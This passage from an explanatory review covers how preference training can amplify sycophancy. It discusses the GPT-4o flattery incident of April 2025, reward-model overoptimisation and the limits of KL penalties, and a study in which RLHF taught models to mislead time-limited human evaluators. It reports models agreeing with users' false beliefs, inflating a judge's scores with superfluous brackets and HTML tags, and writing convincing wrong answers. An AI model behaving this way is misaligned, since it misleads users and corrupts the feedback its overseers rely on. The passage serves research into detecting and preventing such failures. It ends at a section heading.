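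The datasets differ most where the user was wrong. On invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The negative gap means that labellers in Community Alignment slightly preferred responses that challenged the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not show a general preference for flattery. They add that a dataset full of valid claims could teach a model to associate agreement with reward even if every label is sensible.

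Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why a labeller might reward agreement with a false claim. A supportive answer may feel kinder, or the labeller may hold the same false belief. If the second reason matters, the bias should be strongest when people judge replies to their own prompts. Chatbot Arena's voters do that, which fits its large gap, but the datasets also differ in topics, instructions and annotators. The researchers didn't test this conjecture.

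### How training amplifies a preference for agreement

Shapira and colleagues work out when a fixed reward makes a model more sycophantic. Let g be 1 if a response agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. The best policy multiplies each reference probability by e^(r/β) and rescales, so its rate of agreement is the reference model's average of g e^(r/β), divided by Z, the average of e^(r/β). Subtracting the original rate of agreement leaves a covariance:

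$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(g,\; e^{r/\beta}\big)$$

Agreement therefore rises exactly when the reference model's agreeing responses get larger multipliers, on average, than its correcting ones. Let p be the original rate of agreement, and let m₁ and m₀ be the average multipliers of the agreeing and correcting responses. The change is then

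$$p(1-p)\,\frac{m_1 - m_0}{Z}$$

When β is large, the policy moves only a little and each multiplier is close to 1 + r/β. Sycophancy changes by roughly p(1 − p)Δ/β, where Δ is the average reward of agreeing responses minus that of correcting ones. Under light training, sycophancy therefore rises if Δ is positive, which is called the mean-gap condition.

Under heavier training, rare high scores can matter more than averages. Suppose every agreeing response scores 1. Of the corrections, 95% score 0 and the other 5%, which are excellent, score 5. The average correction scores 0.25, so agreement rises at β = 2. At β = 1, where training is heavier, the excellent corrections dominate and agreement falls. A few flattering responses with very high scores could reverse the outcome in the same way.

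Best-of-N selection follows the same pattern, but the multiplier becomes N times U^(N−1), where U is the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher than the given response. A larger N puts more weight on the highest-scoring responses, so agreement grows if agreeing responses are common among them.

#### From labels to a reward gap

The gap Δ comes from the labels. Two agreeing responses tell a reward model nothing about agreement versus correction, so only mixed pairs, with one response of each kind, matter. Shapira and colleagues define a bias statistic as the average log-odds that the agreeing response wins such a pair:

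$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{mixed pairs}}\left[\log\frac{P(y_{\text{agree}} \text{ beats } y_{\text{correct}})}{1 - P(y_{\text{agree}} \text{ beats } y_{\text{correct}})}\right]$$

If people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, a reward model with unlimited labels and capacity learns a gap Δ equal to B.

B can be negative even when agreement wins most mixed pairs. Suppose nine tenths of the agreeing responses beat a correction 60% of the time, and the remaining tenth are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of mixed pairs, but B is −0.09 because log-odds give heavy weight to near-certain losses. An audit that only counts wins could therefore get the direction of the effect wrong.

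Real choices don't fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. If all the probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, and the reward model's predictions for mixed pairs are off by ε on average, then Δ is at least B − ε/(δ(1 − δ)). With δ = 0.1 and an average error of two percentage points, a B of 0.49 still guarantees a gap of about 0.27. With larger errors, the bound no longer guarantees a positive gap, and Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which B is 0.32 and the learned gap is slightly negative.

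#### A worked example

Suppose labellers prefer an answer that agrees with the false belief over one that corrects it 62% of the time, which gives a reward gap of 0.5. For simplicity, assume all agreeing answers have one score and all corrections have another. The table shows how often the best policy agrees with the false belief.

| Agreement before training | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
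| 30% | 41% | 84% | 98% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 11% | 60% |
| 0.01% | 0.016% | 0.12% | 1.5% |

Firmly held knowledge does protect the model. The factor p(1 − p) is tiny when the model almost never agrees, and Shapira and colleagues say that this effectively eliminates the amplification. The table suggests that the protection is weaker than that. At β = 0.2, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 12 whatever the starting point, so a rate of 1% rises to 11%. The same bias is slower to show when the model is confident, but the model must be extremely confident to resist it when β is small.

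The relevant confidence is also the model's confidence after the user has stated the false belief. A model might answer a plain question correctly 99% of the time and still agree with 30% of users who insist on a wrong answer. Biased labels could raise that 30% without changing how the model answers the plain question. The model would then keep its knowledge and its score on an exam benchmark, but correct fewer users who have the facts wrong.

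### Tests on public reward models

Shapira and colleagues measured how common a positive gap is by adding pressure from the user to factual questions from benchmarks such as TruthfulQA and TriviaQA. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer, and in others the user asked if the model was sure of its first answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 responses when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the responses.

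All three reward models gave agreeing responses the higher average score on a similar share of prompts, roughly 30 to 40%. The reward favoured correction on most prompts, so optimising it should reduce sycophancy on those.

The researchers tested this prediction with best-of-N selection on responses from a different model. Selection made agreement more common as N grew on prompts with a positive gap, and less common on the others. A version of the model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the supervised version it started from.

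The experiment is stronger evidence for the direction the theory predicts than for the 30 to 40% figure. The two sets of responses came from different instructions, so they may also differ in length, warmth or assertiveness. The researchers did not control for length or sentiment. The reward models are also much smaller than those developers often use for commercial systems.

### The smallest correction that stops the increase

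If agreement earns too much reward, a developer can subtract some. Shapira and colleagues look for the policy closest in KL to the ordinary RLHF optimum among those that agree with false beliefs no more often than the reference model does. They prove that it is unique, and that ordinary training finds it if each agreeing response to a false belief loses

$$\lambda(x) = \max\left(0,\; \beta \log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

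from its reward. In the worked example the penalty is 0.5, exactly the size of the gap, and the model goes back to agreeing 30% of the time. The rest of the reward keeps its effect. The correction only prevents an increase, so it leaves the original 30% in place.

Computing a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, and the penalties might not carry over to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a version with a single penalty for all prompts. Both versions need a program that recognises agreement and a way to tell when the user's belief is false. Agreement can be subtle, as when a response selects only the facts that suit the user, and a policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues did not test their correction in training, but they cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement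 score from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

### Is preference training the main cause?

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, November 2026) suggests that much sycophancy in open models is present before preference training. The researchers tested three model families at each stage of training, measuring how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects (SycEval), how often it sides with the user's opinions, and how often it protects the user's self-image when giving advice. The table gives the scores in percent after supervised fine-tuning and then after preference training with DPO or a related method.

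| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Sides with the user's opinion | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Protects the user's self-image | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it in another four. The average change over all nine was only 0.3 points. OLMo's largest rise in siding with the user, 11.7 points, came after preference training, during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

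These results are consistent with the theory, which predicts a rise on some prompts and a fall on others, but they are a reason not to blame preference training by default. They are weaker evidence about human labellers than the title implies, because GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for Tülu's DPO stage. Larger models that had themselves gone through preference training also wrote much of the supervised data, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a human bias could have reached the supervised stage through them. They also found, from the models' internal activations, that the preferred responses in the preference data expressed sycophancy more strongly than the rejected ones in all three model families.

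Replacing people with an automated judge doesn't necessarily remove the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rule for social harmony rewarded responses that avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO on each set of rules. Models rewarded for these values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for models rewarded for the opposite values. The effect is small, and the researchers had picked the 20 values because they were likely to cause it. Randomly chosen values raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

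### GPT-4o in April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a commercial product came from an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the model's sycophancy to too much weight on short-term feedback. OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes an update that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, alongside changes to how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

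Changing how reward signals are weighted can have this effect even if the original reward is sound. Suppose the primary reward scores a frank answer one point higher than a flattering one, while users' votes score the flattering answer two points higher. The frank answer has the higher combined score as long as the votes have less than a third of the total weight. Just above that, the flattering answer scores higher, and further training makes flattery more common.

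Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Those user tests relied partly on thumbs-up votes and side-by-side choices, so they shared the new reward's bias and were unlikely to expose it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. The company gave more weight to the users' approval and released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

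The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night to limit the harm and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch.

OpenAI could establish what it had changed, which tests it had run and why it had released the model, but it was less certain what had caused the shift towards sycophancy. Its "early assessment" was that the changes had caused it in combination. It said that user feedback "can sometimes" favour agreeable responses and had likely amplified the shift. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither account reports retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would test that signal's effect directly.

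### How sycophantic were models in 2026?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as well as older models, on 3,298 messages written to tempt a model into agreeing when it shouldn't. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across models. These rates are not estimates for everyday use, because the messages were deliberately tempting. Newer flagship models have also appeared since the study.

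Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message made all 14 models give way to the user more often, by 7.0 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. Models gave way most often to users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement (34%, compared with 14% for the most open users).

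Measured sycophancy also depends on the wording of the test. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of SycEval, cites evidence that it changes substantially when the user asks a question instead of making an assertion. *SWAY* (2026) finds the same pattern with its own sycophancy score, on posts from people asking whether they were in the wrong. Scores were lower for questions than for plain statements, both for a Llama model (0.20 to 0.31, down from 0.40 to 0.64) and for a Claude Sonnet model (almost zero, down from 0.14 to 0.20).

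## Does staying close to the pretrained model prevent reward gaming?

A KL penalty limits reward gaming but does not prevent it. As a policy moves away from the reference model, its true reward typically rises to a peak and then falls, while its proxy reward keeps rising. A penalty can stop the policy before its true reward falls, but only if the developer knows roughly where the peak is. It also does not make the reward model more accurate. More labels allow a larger gain in true reward, though a 2026 analysis implies that ten times as many would increase that gain by only about 10 to 15%.

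### Measuring overoptimisation

Finding when true reward starts to fall requires measuring it at many points in training, and asking people each time is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as a "gold" reward model and treated its score as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 policy against each proxy, using either best-of-N selection or PPO without a KL penalty.

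With both methods, the gold reward rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two simple formulas describe the gain in gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

Here, *a* measures how fast true reward rises at first, and *b* measures how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Both depend on the reward model and the optimisation method. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results only up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

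The table shows the best-of-N formula with the illustrative values a = 1 and b = 0.2. The KL column uses the usual formula for best-of-N.

| Responses drawn (N) | KL (nats) | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 147 | 4 | 1.20 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 1.25 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 1.20 |
| 24 million | 16 | 0.80 |
| 200 billion | 25 | 0 |

The gain peaks at 6.25 nats, and at 25 nats the policy is no better than when it started. Drawing six responses gives nearly two thirds of the largest possible gain. The curve is flat near the peak, so drawing 150 or 20,000 responses instead of 1,400 loses only about 4% of the gain.

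After the peak, true reward falls more slowly under the formula for reinforcement learning than under the one for best-of-N. Best-of-N loses all its gain at four times the KL of its peak, and reinforcement learning at e² times, or about 7.4. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, for example, the reinforcement learning peak is at 7.4 nats and the gain disappears at 55. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to zero KL, where its slope is infinite.

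PPO also used far more KL than best-of-N to achieve the same gain. Best-of-N chooses among responses from the initial policy, so its KL grows only with the logarithm of N. Each PPO step starts from the previous step's policy, and without a penalty the KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that movement may be unrelated to the reward. We can therefore infer little about what KL is safe for one method from what is safe for another. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike, and PPO reached a higher peak gold reward.

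Larger proxy reward models had a smaller b, so policies could be optimised further against them before gold reward fell. More labels also helped, but proxies of every size were barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for a 6-billion-parameter policy as for the 1.2-billion-parameter one, though the larger policy gained less because it started out better.

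### Why true reward falls instead of levelling off

Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall on its own. Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves. Among responses with a high proxy score, the share of the excess that is real is then

$$\frac{\text{variance of true reward}}{\text{variance of true reward} + \text{variance of error}}$$

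If the two variances are equal, every gain in proxy reward raises true reward by half as much, so true reward never goes down.

True reward falls only if the reward model's errors get worse as the policy moves towards high scores. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers are always better. It may learn that extra length always helps, and the policy then produces answers longer than any in the data, where extra length no longer helps. They expect errors of this kind to explain most of the decline. In other experiments with InstructGPT, they observed very long answers even where a short one would have been better.

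Their experiment leaves out overoptimisation caused by errors in human labels. The gold model's labels were correct by definition, so the only errors were those the proxy made in learning from them. If the human labels used to train a gold model shared a bias, its scores would not reveal that bias.

### Does adding a penalty help?

Gao and colleagues also ran PPO with KL penalties of different sizes. With a penalty, the policy stopped changing sooner, but its gold reward at any given KL was the same as without one, so the penalty in effect worked like early stopping. It also raised the proxy reward at a given KL, which widened the gap between the apparent and the real gain.

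A penalty can still help when a run would otherwise go far past its peak in true reward, because it has the same effect as stopping early. But choosing the right penalty requires measuring true reward, and a developer who can do that could simply stop training at the peak. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings. They also note that PPO already limits how much the policy changes at each step, which slows the growth of KL even without an explicit penalty.

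In a more recent comparison, the penalty mattered more when the reward was easy to game. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained Qwen 2.5 models with a variant of GRPO that lacks PPO's built-in limit. They used a reward model to train one set of models to follow general instructions, with GPT-4.1-Nano supplying the preferences and judging the results. They trained other models on school mathematics (GSM8K), where the reward came either from a program that checked the answer or from a small language model that saw the correct answer and graded the response from 1 to 5.

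| Reward and test | Model size | Before | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model: instructions, win rate % | 1.5B | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 |
| Reward model: instructions, win rate % | 3B | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 |
| Model as judge: mathematics, accuracy % | 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 |
| Model as judge: mathematics, accuracy % | 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 |
| Program: mathematics, accuracy % | 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 |
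| Program: mathematics, accuracy % | 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 |

With the program as the reward, the penalty made no real difference to the larger model and limited the smaller one's improvement. With the judge as the reward, the penalty prevented a collapse. Without it, the policies learned to inflate the judge's scores, for example by adding superfluous brackets and HTML tags, and the larger model ended up far worse at mathematics than before training. On the same questions, with a penalty in both cases, the larger model still finished 17 points lower with the judge than with the program.

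On the instruction task, the researchers stopped each run early based on its win rate, and the penalised runs still did better. The penalty must therefore have done more than shorten training, which conflicts with Gao and colleagues' account. PPO may explain the difference, since it already keeps the steps small and leaves an explicit penalty less to add. Distance from the initial policy doesn't determine the outcome, however. In a summarisation test with a gold reward model, no value of β matched a variant that periodically resets the reference model to the current policy.

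### Overoptimisation without a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall with DPO, although it has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 human comparisons of Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of β each. They then used GPT-4 to compare each model's summaries with those in the dataset.

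For all three losses, the win rate rose with KL up to a point and then dropped. When β was small and the policy could move far, the win rate often peaked a quarter of the way through a single pass over the data. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest and deteriorated almost immediately. IPO, whose loss discourages large margins, deteriorated less and showed little or no decline at 6.9 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic curve in d fitted them about equally well, so the exact shape is uncertain. Each win rate came from 256 prompts, so its margin of error is about six percentage points.

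For DPO and SLiC, the training loss and the accuracy with which the policy's implied rewards ranked pairs both had little relation to the win rate. For IPO the relation was weak, and existed only because larger models did better on both measures. A developer who watches only these training statistics could therefore train well past the peak win rate without noticing.

#### Where the probability goes

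The DPO loss involves only the responses in the dataset, so it does not penalize moving probability to other responses. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. One labeller prefers the first response to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody has judged the third. The DPO loss is then lowest when the policy multiplies the first two probabilities by the same factor. Probabilities of 0.50, 0.50 and 0 therefore minimize the loss, and so do probabilities of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98.

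The last policy is 2.2 nats from the reference model and nearly always gives a response that no one has evaluated. RLHF's explicit KL penalty would penalize that distance, but the DPO loss is the same for both policies for any β. In practice, the network's structure and the course of training determine which solution training reaches. When Rafailov and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on a single preference between two sequences, all three losses moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

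#### A tight constraint and the preference for length

Staying close to the reference model did not stop the policies from learning to favour longer responses. Response length explained more of the variation in a policy's implied reward when the model was smaller, and also when the policy had to stay closer to the reference model. The researchers suggest that a model with limited capacity or a limited KL budget relies on the simplest features in the labels. If so, a strong KL penalty could make a policy's changes both smaller and more superficial.

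Adding a length penalty to DPO did not stop the 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate from falling at high KL, and at low KL the win rate was lower than with ordinary DPO. Length was evidently only one of several features the policies had exploited.

### When gaming costs almost no KL

The penalty assumes that a policy has to move a long way before it can do much damage. That depends on how common very high scores are under the reference model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the proxy reward as the sum of true reward and an error. They distinguish light-tailed errors, for which extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast, from heavy-tailed errors, for which they become rare more slowly. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.)

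Suppose a policy behaves exactly like the reference model, except that with probability p it gives a response from some very high-scoring set. If the reference model produces such responses with a much smaller probability q, the KL divergence is approximately

$$p \log\frac{p}{q}$$

A policy could raise the average proxy reward by 100 by giving responses that score about one million with probability 0.0001. The resulting KL divergence from the reference model depends on how rarely that model gives such responses. If the reference model exceeds a score of t with probability t⁻², it gives them with probability 10⁻¹², and the divergence is about 0.002 nats. If it exceeds t with probability e⁻ᵗ instead, the divergence is about 100 nats, and any policy that raises the average by 100 must diverge by at least about 95 nats.

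In the heavy-tailed case, using rarer and more extreme responses makes the KL divergence smaller still. Giving one response in a hundred million a score of ten billion also raises the average by 100, with a KL divergence of less than a millionth of a nat. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward, some policy has an average proxy reward as high as you like and a KL divergence as close to zero as you like. If the high scores come from error alone, such a policy is no better than the reference model. It gives ordinary responses nearly all the time and occasionally produces one that the reward model scores extremely highly.

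The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training will find them. Reinforcement learning learns from the responses it samples, and it would almost never sample one with a probability of 10⁻¹². Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that proxy reward and KL would both grow during training. A bounded reward also rules the problem out, since no response can then receive a reward of a million. Sabbaghi and colleagues used such a reward, ranging from 0 to 1, in the safety training described earlier. But a bound can distort a reward whose extremes matter, such as a share-trading agent's profits and losses.

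#### What the tails of real reward models look like

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter model called Starling. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. The scores looked light-tailed, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous.

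Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The highest-scoring sequence they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary responses, and the chat model would almost never have written it. Producing it 1% of the time would move a policy about 13 nats from the chat model, a large shift, and raise its average reward by only about 0.02. However, the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too.

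#### Light tails are not enough

Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises true reward without limit if the error and true reward are independent and light-tailed, and true reward has no upper bound. Gao and colleagues' policies nevertheless got worse, probably because real errors are not independent of true reward.

A variation on one of Kwa and colleagues' examples shows how much this matters. Suppose true quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad responses exactly right, but for middling ones, within one standard deviation of the average, it makes random errors with a standard deviation of 2. The errors are light-tailed and favour neither good nor bad responses. If we select only responses that score at least 8, an excellent response qualifies only if its quality is at least 8 standard deviations above average,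 which almost never happens. A middling response needs an error of at least 3.5 standard deviations, which is rare but far more likely. Nearly everything selected is therefore middling, however high the threshold.

Human labels could plausibly produce such a pattern, since people find some kinds of response harder to judge than others. A KL penalty would make the policy select less strongly for high reward, but it would not distinguish excellent responses from those that scored well by luck.

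### How far do the labels allow a policy to move?

Gao and colleagues found that more labels gave a better result but couldn't find a clean formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, a paper from September 2026, propose one. If K is the KL budget and M the number of labels, the largest attainable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(K, \log M)}$$

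This formula takes the lower of two limits on the gain in average true reward. Assume that the true rewards of possible responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Raising the average by Δ then requires moving at least Δ²/(2σ²) nats from the pretrained model, so a limit of K nats allows a gain of at most σ√(2K). The second limit comes from the labels. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and in this simplified model they provide no information about any others. The best of n draws from a bell curve is on average at most σ√(2 log n) above the mean, so even someone who knew the exact ranking of those 2M responses could not gain more than about σ√(2 log 2M).

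The full version of the second limit replaces M with pM, where p is the share of all responses relevant to a given prompt, because most labels concern other prompts. The researchers also construct policies that come within a constant factor of the combined limit.

According to this theory, the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of labels. A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the labels unused, while a larger one lets the policy move further from the pretrained model without reliable guidance. The table leaves out p and other constants.

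| Labels (M) | Useful KL budget, log M (nats) | Relative gain, √log M | Increase from ten times more labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 2.63 | |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 3.03 | 15% |
| 100,000 | 11.5 | 3.39 | 12% |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 3.72 | 10% |

Each tenfold increase in labels adds 2.3 nats to the useful budget, and the improvement gets smaller each time. A developer who pays $5,000 for 10,000 labels would have to spend $50,000 to gain another 12%. These budgets are not recommended settings, because nobody knows p for a real dataset, and Gao and colleagues found that different methods use KL very differently.

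#### The experiment

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its labels. Qwen3-4B-Instruct generated the responses, 600 for each of 1,000 prompts. They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses per prompt and recorded the highest average gold reward at any level of optimisation. They optimised either by best-of-N or by reweighting the sampled responses with the formula for the best RLHF policy. This reweighting approximates what ideal KL-penalised training would produce.

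When the labels were exact, curves based on √log M, where M is the number of labels, explained 97 to 99% of the variation in peak reward. Curves based on √M explained 72 to 80%, and straight lines in M explained about half. The data therefore show clearly that returns diminish at a roughly logarithmic rate. They give weaker evidence for the square root, because log M only doubles between 600 and 300,000 labels, and √log M and log M produce similar curves over that range. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well as √log M with exact labels and slightly better with noisy ones.

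#### With noisy labels

In the noisy version, the researchers drew each label at random from the Bradley-Terry formula, and 33.6% of the 300,000 labels differed from the exact ones. This is far more than the 15% error rate that would account for typical disagreement between human labellers, but the changes fell mostly on close pairs, where a wrong label does less harm. The same formula still explained about 95 to 96% of the variation.

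If the formula holds, random noise has little effect on the attainable gain. When a third of all labels are flipped uniformly at random, a developer needs about nine times as many to learn a preference equally well. With 300,000 labels, cutting the information to a ninth would reduce √log M by about 9%. This estimate combines two separate theories, and no experiment has tested it directly. It also covers only random noise, because the formula treats a bias that labellers share as part of the reward.

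#### What remains untested

The labels came from a model, and the researchers never trained a policy, since both methods only select or reweight responses the initial model had already generated. They name testing the law with human preferences and with real policy training as next steps. Best-of-N also stopped at 8,192 responses, or about 8 nats, while some trained policies in earlier sections moved much further from the initial model.

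The number of prompts also rose with the number of labels. Each prompt had 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Part of the improvement may come from training on more kinds of question. Human datasets often have only one or a few comparisons per prompt, and spreading 10,000 labels over thousands of prompts might produce a better or worse reward model than concentrating them on 33.

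The theory gives an upper bound on how much a policy can gain, but it does not predict how much the policy will lose if it moves too far from the pretrained model. A developer still needs to measure true reward to find that out.

### Protection against forgetting is not protection against gaming

KL divergence measures how much the probabilities of responses have changed, not whether the change is good. Raising a model's accuracy from 50% to 100% requires at least 0.69 nats, while the rise in agreement from 30% to 84% in the earlier sycophancy example requires only 0.63. Any limit on KL divergence that allows the improvement in accuracy therefore also allows the increase in agreement, and the reward determines which one happens.

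A model can keep its general knowledge and still game its reward. KL on the training prompts is often a useful guide to forgetting, as Shenfeld and colleagues found. A policy that has moved by less than a nat may well score as before on unrelated benchmarks, but it may also have become much more flattering. Conversely, Chen and colleagues' number-puzzle model moved very far without forgetting, and it had little opportunity for gaming because a program checked its answers.

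A penalty for moving away from the reference model is most useful against gaming when the reward model is accurate on text like the reference model's and unreliable elsewhere. The penalty then keeps the policy away from unusual text, such as strings of brackets or cheerful nonsense, that the reward model wrongly scores highly. It gives little protection against errors the reward model makes on ordinary text, such as favoring length, agreement or confident wording, because the policy can exploit these while staying close to the reference model.

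Choosing β, the penalty strength, is a compromise even in the favourable case. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that a strong penalty keeps the policy's performance close to the reference model's, so it works well only if the reference model is already good. A weak penalty lets the policy exploit the reward's errors. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" because the policy still maximises the same faulty score within a smaller region. It argues for improving the score itself.

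Ackermann and colleagues report that many developers have stopped using the penalty where a program checks the answers, although some keep it for stability. Exact rewards leave less room for gaming, and on-policy training already limits forgetting. Neither reason applies to a reward model trained on human labels. A developer who drops the penalty there needs another way to detect when true reward begins to fall, such as regular judgements from people whose choices were not used to train the reward model.

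## Can a model learn to win approval without doing better work?

A model can learn to win approval without doing better work if whoever judges its answers can't tell which ones are right. In a 2024 experiment, preference training made a model's answers more convincing but hardly more accurate, and the people checking them made more mistakes than before. A later reanalysis found that the reward model had not been given the facts in one of the experiment's two tasks. When it was given them, similar training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. In simulations, models also learned to give harmful answers only to the few users who would reward such answers, and data from real users support part of that result.

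A careful, honest labeller with no preference for length or flattery will still approve wrong answers if checking them takes more time or knowledge than the labeller has.

### Judging answers against the clock

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) separately measured whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time judges it correct, and what score it earns in training. This required tasks with known answers, so the study used reading questions from the QuALITY dataset and programming problems from the APPS dataset.

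Each reading question was about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, which would take most adults around 15 minutes to read. The model picked one of two answers and argued for it. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. For the programming problems, the model wrote a Python program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could write and run their own tests. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the official tests, an average of 34 per problem.

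The researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter models with PPO, one for each task. For the questions, they tried one reward model fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments and another fitted to general preferences from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements of programs to fit a reward model, so they based the reward on how evaluators tested programs. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest official tests. This crude rule correlated with human verdicts (0.59) almost as well as different people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

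The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program in Python. They judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which, and earned more when they were right. The table gives their results on 250 questions or problems per task. The column for wrong answers accepted covers only items that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training reward | Approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
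|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy barely rose in any of the three cases. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than a coin toss. They didn't put in less effort, since they used the full three minutes on questions both before and after training and spent slightly longer on programs (558 seconds, up from 540). Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the row, made more errors after training, so a few gullible people did not drive the result.

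### What made the wrong answers convincing

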